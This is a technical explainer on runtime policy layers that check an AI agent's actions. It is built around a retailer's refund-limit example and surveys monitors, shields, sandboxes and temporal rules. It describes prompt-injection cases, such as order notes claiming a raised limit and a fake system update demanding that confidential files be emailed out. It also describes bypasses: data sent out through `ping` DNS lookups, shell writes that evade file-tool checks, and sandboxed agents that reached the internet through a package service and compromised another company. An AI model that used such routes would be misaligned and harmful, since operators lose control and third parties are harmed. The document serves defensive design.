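# Inserting rules into a running AI agent's decision loop and verifying that they hold

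## What a runtime policy layer is and what can be verified about it

A runtime policy layer is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks each step the agent is about to take against rules the agent didn't write. Companies use these layers with agents that pay out money, write to customers or change files without a person watching every step. The rules can change while the agent works, and someone will eventually ask for evidence that they hold.

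An agent is a system in which a model, now usually a large language model, repeatedly chooses actions, has them executed and reads the results. This cycle is the decision loop. An action is a step with an effect outside the model, such as a tool call, a shell command, a message or a payment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model picks the steps, their order and their number during the run. Two runs of the same task can differ, and a run can take a handful of steps or thousands. An agent therefore has no single behaviour that could be verified before release.

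A hypothetical online retailer runs a customer-service agent with tools for reading orders, sending email and issuing refunds. The retailer wants no refund above $200. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a similar case, in which a retailer's agent could, without controls, refund more than its limit or look up one customer's data while serving another.

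### One turn of the loop

A customer writes that a $140 kettle arrived broken. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, puts this message and the list of tools into the model's context. The model produces text that includes a request to read the order. The orchestrator recognises the request, calls the order tool and adds the result to the context, which completes one turn. On the next turn, the model reads the order and produces a request to refund $140.

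At this point no money has moved. As AWS points out, a language model cannot affect the outside world directly, since the orchestrator has to turn its output into a call. Between the request and the call, a component called the monitor can apply outside rules by checking the proposed action before it takes effect. Any place in the loop where something can stop or alter an action is an enforcement point. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, about the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, lists three possible decisions: allow the call, deny it, or require approval. A monitor could also change the call, for instance by cutting a $260 refund to $200.

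If the policy layer refuses an action, the loop continues, and the model should receive the refusal in place of the result. *Kairos* (2026), a design in which the monitor can hold effects back before releasing them, requires this. An agent that never receives the refusal continues as if the action had taken effect, so the retailer's agent would email the customer about a refund that does not exist.

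The refund call is only one possible place for a checkpoint. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification, which defines five checkpoints: input, language model, state, tool execution and output. For the retailer, these are roughly the customer's message, the call to the model, whatever the agent has stored, the refund itself and the reply.

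An agent's policy is the set of rules that someone imposes on it from outside, such as what the retailer lets the refund agent do. Reinforcement learning uses the same word for the agent's own mapping from states to actions, such as what the refund agent would do on reading a complaint. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy in the first sense as a function that gives the probability of a violation based on four inputs: which agent is acting, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. For a hard limit like $200, the probability is either 0 or 1.

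According to Kaptein and colleagues, if the retailer only wrote the limit into the model's instructions, a large refund would be less likely, but nothing would block one if the model still tried to issue it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) has a compact definition of the monitor, as a triple (μ₀, *mdecide*, *mnext*). The first item is a starting state. The function *mdecide* takes the current state, a tool and the tool's arguments, and returns a response together with a new state. The function *mnext* updates the state after a step the agent has taken. In one example the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading untrusted text removes some of them. For the refund agent the state might be the total already refunded on an order. A monitor that keeps this total can refuse a second $140 refund for the same kettle, and one that compares each amount with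 200 will let it through. (Memory does not make every rule enforceable, but it widens the range.)

Suppose the retailer lowers the limit to $100 while the agent is in a conversation. This is policy injection, the authorised insertion or replacement of a policy while the agent is operating. Prompt injection, by contrast, is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a customer might write in the order notes that management has raised the limit to $2,000, and the model may well act on the note and request the refund. If the limit is stored outside the model, where only authorised staff can edit it, the monitor still checks the refund against the retailer's limit.

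The policy layer consists of all the components outside the model that store, evaluate and enforce the policy. Any guarantee about the layer assumes that certain parts, the trusted components, work correctly. Security researchers call these the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor and the policy itself among the trusted components. It excludes the model and generally also excludes tools and their outputs, except for parts of a tool that enforcement depends on.

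The same distinction applies to the facts that a rule uses. In an AWS example about bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's tool call. Using a number from the model is harmless when the tool will act on that same number, as with the amount of a refund, but it would be a mistake to rely on the model's claim that the kettle was broken.

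### From Anderson's reference monitor to the agent gateway

The idea is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that the US Air Force had asked about shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, and did little against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

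- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can modify is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. For input and output, the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Even if the supervisor counted as part of the mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Attackers had also broken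 the supervisor in several penetration exercises. The concept explicitly assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that someone protects the premises and the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

Interest in the idea returned in 2025 and 2026 with language-model agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the system around a model should treat it as an operating system treats a process, checking its requests because it may be faulty or hostile. The analogy is good but imperfect, and the paper describes its limits. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can set its permissions in advance, but an agent gets its task in conversation, and that task can change. A rule may also be written in terms of "sensitive data" when the monitor has only a file path to check.

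*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's three criteria to current defences for agents and finds that only those outside the model can be both impossible to bypass and tamper-proof. But being outside the model does not guarantee these properties. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor that intercepts every tool call, but reports that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that its verifiable part is a text matcher that an adversary can evade.

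Several vendors now offer runtime policy controls. AWS previewed its policy layer on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and announced its general release on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and blocks each one unless a rule permits it. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, published in April 2026, describes an open-source package whose policy engine Microsoft compares to an operating-system kernel. Microsoft reports that the package adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to 99% of decisions. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway similar to AWS's that can also check outgoing tool calls against constraints written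 in plain language. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines permission rules with a model's assessment of each action and an optional sandbox.

These products check actions in different ways. The managed engine in Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, accepts fixed rules, classifiers and language model judgments. *Tether* (2026) notes that many production systems already have a second language model review commands before they run. Such a model may catch problems that no one thought to write a rule for, but it is hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that no formal specification defines which actions the reviewing model should allow after which histories, so its decisions cannot be proved correct.

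### Five claims about one refund limit

Anderson already divided the task of certification in two. One had to prove that the design was secure, and then show that each system built from it matched the design. For an agent whose rules change while it works, the task divides further. A verifier is whoever must be satisfied that the policy holds, whether that is the operator, an auditor, a customer or a regulator. When the retailer says "our agent can't refund more than $200", a verifier may want any of the following:

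1. The rule says what the retailer meant.
2. The current version of the rule is in force.
3. Every refund goes through the monitor before it takes effect.
4. The monitor decides correctly.
5. Someone outside the company can confirm all this.

Proving one of these does not prove the others, because each concerns something different. Whether the rule is right depends on its text and on what people wanted. Whether it is in force depends on how the running system is configured at a given moment. Coverage depends on every route to the payment service, and the correctness of decisions depends on the code and its inputs. Outside confirmation depends on the records and who produced them.

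The refund rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* allows the tool when the amount is less than 200. If the retailer's rule is "at most $200", the AWS rule is wrong in one case, because it refuses a refund of exactly $200. A proof that the engine evaluates Cedar correctly would not catch this error, because the rule as written does refuse that refund. "At most $200" also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each refund or to the total refunded on an order.

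A rule can be enforced as written and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent. Claude Code once required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let `ping` run without it. An attacker's hidden instructions got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the DNS lookups that `ping` triggers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this as a failure of least privilege and information flow, not of complete mediation. That seems right, because the permission check applied its list correctly.

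A correct rule can be installed without blocking anything yet. AWS lets an administrator choose whether a gateway enforces a set of rules or only logs the decisions they would produce. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* likewise recommends starting in an audit mode, which reports what the rules would have blocked, before switching to enforcement. During this logging stage, the retailer could show an auditor that the correct rule is installed on the correct gateway, but a $900 refund that the rule should block would still go through.

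Coverage, the condition that every action under the policy passes through the monitor before it takes effect, has the longest record of failure. Anderson called this condition "always invoked", and it later became known as complete mediation. AWS specifies that its enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. Google Cloud says two of its managed runtimes do this routing automatically, so anyone running an agent elsewhere presumably has to check the routing too. *Ring-0 by Default* found that three command-line agents check file paths in one tool but not in another, so an agent whose file tool blocks a write can complete it through the shell.

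The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had the same structure on a larger scale. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes could not connect to the internet directly, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send outside requests on their behalf. Even a perfect block on direct connections would not have closed this route. The agents used it to reach the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

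Evidence that the monitor decides correctly ranges from tests to proofs. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests for its toolkit, but tests cannot guarantee correct decisions in untested cases. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation language for agents. Its monitor runs functions whose properties the developers proved beforehand in Lean, a proof assistant. The paper lists what is trusted without proof, including the Python code that carries calls to the proved core, the judgments of scanners and the behaviour of outside tools. Human approval is trusted too, because the monitor can check that an approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but not that the reviewer judged well.

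Even a proved decision can be wrong if the facts it relies on are wrong. Faithful observation means that these facts correctly describe the action and its history. The amount of a refund appears in the call to the refund tool, but a shell command may do much that its text doesn't reveal. *Kairos* objects to monitors at the tool-call layer because they see only the actions an agent declares. To address this problem, *Tether* traces the system calls a command makes and infers from them what the command did.

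Even if all of this holds for the retailer, an outsider has only the retailer's word or its records to go on. AgentCore logs every policy evaluation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). An auditor could read the log and find no refund above $200, but a payment that bypassed the gateway would not appear there. Hiring people to attack the system provides limited assurance. Anderson observed that if they find flaws, nobody knows whether they found them all, and if they find none, the system's security is still unknown.

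## Choosing where in the loop the rule acts

The retailer could put its $200 refund limit in at least six places, from the text the model reads to the payment service that moves the money. A rule placed near the model can use the whole conversation, including what the customer seems to want. The payment service may receive only an account number and an amount, but a rule there catches every request that arrives, by whatever route. The places also differ in which components must work correctly for the rule to hold.

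### Text in the model's context

The easiest option is to write the rule into the prompt. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes a systematic way of doing this, called codified policies. The operator writes rules in ordinary language or a special-purpose language and manages them like code, with versions and tests. A program then inserts the current rules into the model's context between policy tags. In one example, the rules forbid an email assistant from sending or changing emails and from processing any marked "Confidential". The operator can update the rules without retraining the model or rebuilding the agent.

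A rule in this position covers everything the model reads, but it can't stop anything by itself. In the email example, the mail tool has already returned the week's messages, including ten confidential ones, before the model leaves those ten out of its summary. The only sign of compliance is the model's statement that it excluded them. Neelou and colleagues accept that some models may misread the rules or follow them only partly, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They rely on the framework's other controls as a fallback. Program code outside the model enforces one of these, a certificate listing the tools and files an agent may use. They report no measurements of any control.

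*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares putting a rule in the prompt with putting it in a monitor. The monitor, FORGE, suspends each tool call until it has checked the call against a fixed set of rules. In the first comparison, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini could read files at four levels of secrecy and send email. The user asked it about another company's conflicts of interest. The file on that company contained a fake system update, which claimed that the head of information security had approved an audit and told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in 5 of 5 trials when its prompt contained an instruction against leaking data, and in 0 of 5 under each of three monitor configurations.

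Over the 15 monitored attack trials, the agent tried 17 times to email an outside address, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The monitor did not make the model any harder to fool.

Zero leaks in five trials of one attack on one small model is weak evidence, since at 95% confidence the true leak rate could still be as high as 45%. The better argument for the monitor is that its verdict doesn't depend on the model's wording. Given the same rules and facts, it blocks the email every time, so the trials mostly tested whether it received the right facts.

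The second comparison used GPT-4.1 in a system of five agents that research drug side effects. Before querying a US government database of drug labels, an agent needed a supervisor's approval for its current session. In 15 trials without the monitor, five for each of three questions, the agents broke the rule in every trial and made 40 unauthorised queries in total. With FORGE, the agents attempted 40 unauthorised queries and none went through. Palumbo and colleagues say the unmonitored agents had prompt-based instructions, but their appendix on the study doesn't print them, so it is hard to tell how clearly the prompt stated the rule.

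Their customer-service trials are more informative on this point, because the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the airline's or shop's full rules in the prompt throughout. Nobody planted hidden instructions, though some simulated customers pressed for exceptions. FORGE still blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. Some of those blocks may come from a formal rule that is stricter than the written one. But in the retail trials run without a monitor, the team found 32 calls in which an agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the rules forbid.

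The largest sample comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. A GPT-4o agent went through 4,745 attacked runs in each configuration. Attacks succeeded in 25.2% of runs with no defence, and in 14.1% when a program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding a FORGE policy that checks where an action's arguments came from lowered the rate to 0.9%. Some of that 0.9% were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. The rest occurred in the agent's final reply to the user, which the monitor did not cover.

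The retailer should probably still put the limit in the prompt as well, because the agent can then explain it to customers.

### A second model as judge

A second model that reviews proposed actions can compare each one with the conversation. For example, it might detect that the agent is about to issue a refund to a customer who asked for a replacement kettle.

Palumbo and colleagues used a model in this way for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people over different channels. In their example, a manager asks whether Alex is free this week. The agent with access to Alex's private messages first drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments, a family dinner and stress about a failed client pitch. FORGE passes the draft to a model to check whether it gives reasons for Alex being busy. The model classifies the draft as giving reasons, so the monitor blocks it, and the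 next draft contains only days and times. A fixed rule can control which agent may question which other agent, but this check needs a model because nobody could list every phrasing that reveals a medical appointment. The team describes such checks as inherently probabilistic and leaves their error rate under attack as an open problem.

Anyone who relies on a judge has to trust its reading of text that an attacker may have written. The judge may also lack facts it needs. For example, the command `python report.py` looks the same whether the script draws a chart or uploads the customer list.

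### Limits on what the agent can choose

Both of these methods let the model propose anything. Constrained decoding instead removes some options before the model chooses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The operator supplies a grammar, and at each step a program works out which tokens could still lead to a text that fits it and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

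Suppose the grammar for a refund request allows whole amounts from 1 to 200, and the model is writing "260" digit by digit. After "26" no further digit fits, so the model has to end the number there, and the customer gets $26. The constraint guarantees the form of the request, but not that it makes sense. It also applies only to the current output, so a refund of $200 followed by one of $60 would pass unless someone rebuilds the grammar each turn.

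Constrained decoding needs control over the step that picks each token. A company that rents a model has only as much of that control as the provider offers. The company also has to trust the grammar and the decoding software, and trust the orchestrator to execute only requests produced by constrained decoding.

A coarser limit removes whole tools. AgentDojo includes a filter in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use for it. In Palumbo and colleagues' runs, this filter alone cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 4.2%. It can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task also needs.

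Shields look further ahead, allowing only actions from which the agent can still meet a requirement whatever the environment does. The requirement must be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows at some finite point in the run and cannot be repaired later. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) developed shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* for agents that learn by trial and error, where even one violation during learning may be too many.

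Checking only the next step is not enough for this. Suppose the retailer keeps $200 in a refund account that must never go below zero, and each returned kettle triggers an automatic $140 refund. The agent can accept or decline each return request, and after each decision, at most one customer with an accepted return sends the kettle back. With one accepted return outstanding and the $200 still in the account, accepting another takes no money out at that moment, and each refund is within the limit. But if both customers send their kettles back, the account ends up $80 short, and the agent can do nothing about it.

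A shield rules out the second acceptance by working backwards from the violations. Let *s* be a state, here the balance and the number of outstanding returns. Let δ(*s*, *a*, *e*) be the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* and the environment responds with *e*. The computation starts with *W*₀, the set of all states that don't already violate the requirement, and repeatedly shrinks it:

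*W*ᵢ₊₁ = { *s* in *W*ᵢ : some action *a* has δ(*s*, *a*, *e*) in *W*ᵢ for every *e* }

The first pass removes the state with $60 and one outstanding return, because the customer can send the kettle back whatever the agent does. The second pass removes the state with $200 and two outstanding returns, because one returned kettle leads to the state removed in the first pass. The state with $200 and one outstanding return stays, because the agent can decline further requests and the worst outcome is $60 with nothing outstanding.

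Because there are finitely many states, the process must reach a pass that removes nothing, and the remaining states form a set *W*. In any state in *W*, the shield allows an action exactly when every response of the environment leads to a state in *W*. At least one such action always exists, so the agent always has a move. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

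This guarantee is stronger than any the other methods give, but it needs a finite model that includes everything the environment might do. If two customers can return kettles in the same turn and the model allows only one return, the proof doesn't apply to the real shop. Someone could write such a model for a few tools with simple accounting, but it is hard to see how anyone could write one for an agent with a shell and access to the web.

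### A check on each tool call

A monitor that checks tool calls needs no model of the environment. It can enforce the refund limit using only the amount in the call, but many other rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, an email to a customer is harmless if its content comes from the public price list but is a leak if it comes from another customer's file, and the call may not show where the content came from.

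For this reason, FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as they occur, along with the earlier events that each may depend on. It treats everything a model writes as depending on the entire history the model received. This can cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing dependency would be worse, because the monitor could then overlook the confidential file. Before deciding, the monitor waits until its record includes everything that led up to the proposed action. It also verifies the agent's credentials itself, so the agent's process can't claim a false identity.

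Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action runs, provided that complete mediation and faithful observation hold. FORGE intercepts calls where several agent frameworks start a tool and in two common Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses all of these interception points. The record can also be incomplete if an intercepted function starts several tasks at once, so the monitor may decide without a relevant fact.

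A monitor with fixed rules may still depend on a language model for its inputs. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules make every decision, but a language model extracts some of the inputs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model can only choose from a short list of values, so an attacker can't use it to approve a payment directly. The attacker might still get it to record a fraudulent account number as the user's own, and the rules would then allow the transfer. Anyone verifying a "deterministic" monitor should therefore ask where its inputs come from.

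The check also happens only once, before the action begins. That works for a refund, but a person can step into a robot's path after it has started a permitted movement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation and found that the methods with a check before execution filtered about equally well. Their own framework, which keeps monitoring during execution, detected 61.3% of the problems that arose then, while the methods they compared it with detected none. When conditions drifted, their framework still let 22.2% of unsafe executions continue.

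### System calls in a sandbox

*Tether* finds out what a shell command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system, where changes don't touch the real files. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or a connection. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests and forwards them only if the rules permit everything the command has done so far. The file changes become permanent only if the whole command passes.

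In one example, an agent uploads a status report to GitHub, overwrites the report with a confidential server inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload but refuses the second because the overwritten file now has the inventory's label, a mark such as "sensitive" that travels with data.

System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which bytes went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, *Tether* treats the second as containing data from the first. A search of the whole disk opens secret files, so it counts as reading them even if the agent never uses their contents. The approach also relies on many trusted components: the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, the code that interprets the trace, and the software that compiles and runs the rules. The retailer's refund limit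 would be a poor fit for this level because a refund appears as an encrypted web request, and the prototype decrypts such traffic only for services that the researchers emulated.

*Tether* also has the most direct comparison between fixed rules and a judge. The researchers replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks, some harmless and some with a malicious side task. They also gave the same runs to Auto Mode, the judge in Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested it once with its default rules and once with the written policy added.

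| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Giving the judge the policy reduced its false alarms but made it miss slightly more attacks, because it was inconsistent about requests to hosts outside the permitted list. Neither version caught attacks hidden inside scripts, and the judge could give different verdicts on the same run.

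The totals combine two benchmarks on which the judge performed very differently. With the policy, it missed 35 of 199 harmful runs on MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of system-administration tasks. On LinuxArena, a set of software-engineering tasks, it missed 2 of 145 and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, compared with 5.0% for the fixed rules. A company with work like LinuxArena's might reasonably prefer the judge if it can tolerate an occasional miss. Arguably, 50 of the fixed rules' 74 false alarms were correct, because the agent had edited a protected path that the task didn't ask it to touch.

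The 100% applies only to runs that the researchers call in scope. They first dropped runs that they couldn't replay to the end or whose outside services they couldn't emulate. From the rest, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that the monitor could capture and interpret. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries. It also excluded attacks that can be recognized only from the meaning of the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit, which no formal monitor can judge. The rules therefore caught every attack whose steps were all visible to them, but the figure doesn't estimate the share of all attacks that the system would stop. The selection probably also disadvantages the judge, because models are best at reading content and the runs that most needed it were excluded.

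The policy also had an advantage because the researchers developed it on traces from the benchmarks. They repeatedly tested a model's proposed rules on these traces and had the model revise them. They say they used no information about the side tasks to configure the policy, but a result on new tasks would be more convincing. The attacks in the comparison were also recordings, so the attacker could not react to a refusal.

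### The service that holds the credentials

The last point in the loop where a rule can act is the service that carries out the action. A payment service moves money only for requests with a valid credential, such as a secret key. The retailer could give the refund agent its own key and have the payment service cap refunds on that key at $200. The cap would apply whether the request came from the refund tool, a shell command or a script the agent wrote during the run.

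If the service has no such cap, the monitor can hold the key. FORGE can add a credential to a web request on the server side, so the agent never needs to have it. If the agent got around the monitor, the payment service would reject its request because it had no key. The retailer then has to establish who holds a working key, which is usually easier than tracing every route out of the agent's environment. It still has to look for old keys in configuration files and for other internal services that will make payments on the agent's behalf.

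The drawback is that the payment service has little information about why a refund is being issued. It can limit amounts, recipients and frequency, but it can't distinguish a refund prompted by a genuine complaint from one prompted by an instruction hidden in the order notes. Some services offer only a broad permission to issue refunds, with no limit on the amount. The retailer also has to trust the service's check, which it may be unable to inspect.

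### Matching the point to the rule

A hard limit should act at the point closest to the effect where the necessary facts are available. For the retailer, this means a $200 cap at the payment service, if the service supports one, and a tool-call check that keeps a running total for each order. The limit should also be in the prompt, and a judge could review unusual cases. If the judge can add refusals but not override them, its mistakes can't weaken the cap.

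| Type of rule | Where to apply it | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single action, such as "no refund above $200" | Service that holds the credentials, otherwise the tool-call check | The service's own check, and that no other usable key exists |
| Rule about earlier steps, such as "approval first" or a total per order | Tool-call check with a record of the run | That every call reaches the monitor and the record is complete |
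| Fixed format or closed list of options | Constrained decoding, with a tool-call check behind it | The grammar, the decoding software and the orchestrator |
| Requirement that a permitted step can make impossible to meet later | Shield | The model of everything the environment can do |
| Rule about files or data that shell commands touch | System-call observation in a sandbox | The operating system, the tracer and the interpretation of the trace |
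| Rule about an action that can go wrong while under way, such as a robot's movement | Monitoring during execution | The sensors, and that the monitor can interrupt in time |
| Rule about meaning, such as "don't reveal why someone is busy" | Judge model | The judge's reading, including of text from an attacker |
| Preference about tone or manner | Text in the model's context | The agent's own model |

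## Writing a rule that a monitor can enforce

The retailer has decided where its refund limit will act and now has to write the limit in a form that a program can check. Some requirements can't be written this way. A monitor can stop a payment, but it can't make an agent finish its work, whatever language the rule is written in.

### What refusal can guarantee

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that follows one run of a program and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Three facts about such a monitor restrict the rules it can enforce:

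- It knows only the current run, so the rule has to classify each run as acceptable or unacceptable without comparing it to other runs.
- The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a run become unacceptable in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show by some finite point.

Together these conditions define a safety property. Let *P*(σ) mean that the run σ is acceptable, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ:

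¬*P*(σ) ⇒ there is an *i* such that ¬*P*(σ[..*i*] τ) for every continuation τ

The refund limit fits this definition. Once the agent has paid out $260, the run has broken the rule, even if the customer later sends the money back.

A monitor can also enforce rules that depend on earlier steps. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file, and a machine with two states can enforce it. The machine starts in the "no file read" state, where it accepts every step. The first file read moves it to the "file read" state, where it accepts everything except a send. If the program then tries to send a message, the machine has no transition for that step, so the monitor halts the program. Monitors can generally enforce access rules that depend on history, as Basin et al. (2012) note in their summary of Schneider's result.

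Every rule that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but there are some safety properties it can't enforce. Suppose the retailer promises a reply to every complaint within 24 hours. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment and can't be undone. But when the 24 hours run out, the monitor has no action to refuse, and halting the agent doesn't produce a reply. The retailer would need another mechanism, such as a timer that passes the conversation to a person after 20 hours.

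Without the deadline, the rule is a liveness property rather than a safety property, which means that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. "The task is eventually finished" can't fail at any finite point, because the agent might still finish on the next step.

Non-interference, the requirement that what one party can observe doesn't depend on another party's secrets, fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent tells one customer that refunds take five days. Whether this leaks anything about a second customer depends on what the agent would have written if the second customer's file had been different. That would have been a different run, which the monitor can't observe. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that excludes the leak along with some harmless behaviour. The ban on sending after a file read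 is such a rule, since it also stops messages unrelated to the file.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Schneider's monitor halts the program, whereas an agent's monitor usually refuses one action and lets the loop continue. This works just as well for a safety property, because the forbidden action still doesn't take effect. A monitor that can also delay actions or insert its own can enforce more properties.

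*More Enforceable Security Policies* described monitors with these abilities in 2002. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to programs that may run forever in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They call such a monitor an edit automaton and judge it by two standards. It is sound if the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Transparency excludes a monitor that blocks everything, which is sound for almost any safety property but useless.

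Suppose the retailer's accountant requires every refund to have a matching entry in the ledger. A run violates this rule just after the refund and satisfies it again once the entry is written. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either let the refund through and risk the agent stopping before it writes the entry, or halt the agent at the refund and ruin runs that would have been fine. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry and then release both, or let the refund through and write the entry itself.

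Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable infinite renewal property, meaning a rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to acceptable points. These properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

The proof treats the program's actions as a given sequence, but an agent normally waits for the result of one action before choosing the next. If the ledger entry needs the refund's transaction number, the agent can't write the entry while the monitor is holding the refund, so only insertion would work. The theory also defines correctness by the monitor's complete output and doesn't account for the monitor crashing between the refund and the entry.

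Insertion doesn't make "the task is eventually finished" usefully enforceable either. A monitor could add a closing message to a conversation the agent abandoned, but to resolve the complaint it would have to do the agent's job.

### From single actions to the path so far

The simplest useful rules concern one action at a time. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger (an event), a predicate (a condition) and an enforcement (the response if the condition is met). For the retailer, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, the predicate an amount above $200, and the enforcement a request for a supervisor's confirmation.

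A rule's response matters as much as its condition. AgentSpec's responses include asking the user to confirm and self-examination, in which the agent reviews what it has done. A self-examination rule reliably starts the review, but the model that proposed the action also decides the outcome.

*Tether* groups AgentSpec with systems that judge each call in isolation, which isn't enough for a rule such as "approval first". Kaptein and colleagues give several examples of rules that take the agent's path into account:

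- A high-risk agent may act outside the company only if a human approval appears earlier in its path.
- An agent may use personal data only after a step that checks for such data.
- An agent that has read data on one side of an information barrier, such as a bank's advisory business, may not deal with the trading side. This rule needs a record shared between agents, because one agent may pass the data to another.

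Kaptein and colleagues propose that the monitor keep a short list of values and update it as the agent works, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole path at every step. These values include the highest data sensitivity so far, whether an approval has occurred and the number of steps.

They also claim that no access restriction can enforce a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps, which is too strong if taken literally. An agent with no email tool will never email confidential data, whatever it has read. But the restriction also blocks every harmless email, so in Ligatti and colleagues' terms it is sound but not transparent.

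The approval rule as stated requires only that an approval appear somewhere in the path. If a supervisor approves an email to a courier at step 5, that approval also satisfies the rule when the agent emails a stranger at step 50. A better rule has to connect the approval to the particular action.

### Temporal rules in AgentCore

AWS's agent gateway supports rules that can refer to earlier events in the same session, as AWS's *Temporal policies* describes. Ordinary Cedar rules consider only the current request. The new rules are written in Dogwood, which extends Cedar, so existing Cedar rules remain valid. AWS has released Dogwood as open source (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

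A temporal rule can require that a matching event occurred within a given time, or that a condition has held since some event. It can also count events or add up their values. In one example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was issued in the past hour.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a similar rule against invented account numbers. An agent may transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned that account. If the agent looks up one account and then tries to pay another, the gateway refuses the transfer. A separate rule must permit the lookup, because otherwise the gateway would refuse it and the transfer could never meet its condition.

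For a total per order, the retailer could adapt AWS's example of a cumulative budget. In simplified notation:

```
forbid refund(order, amount)
when the sum of all refund requests for this order
     in the last 24 hours, including this one, is over 200
```

Under this rule the gateway refuses the second $140 refund for the same kettle.

A small mistake in such a rule can make it block actions it should allow. The session's history records a request and its successful response as separate events, and it includes the request under review. A rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one must therefore check for earlier responses. If it checked for requests, each transfer would match its own request, and the gateway would refuse every transfer.

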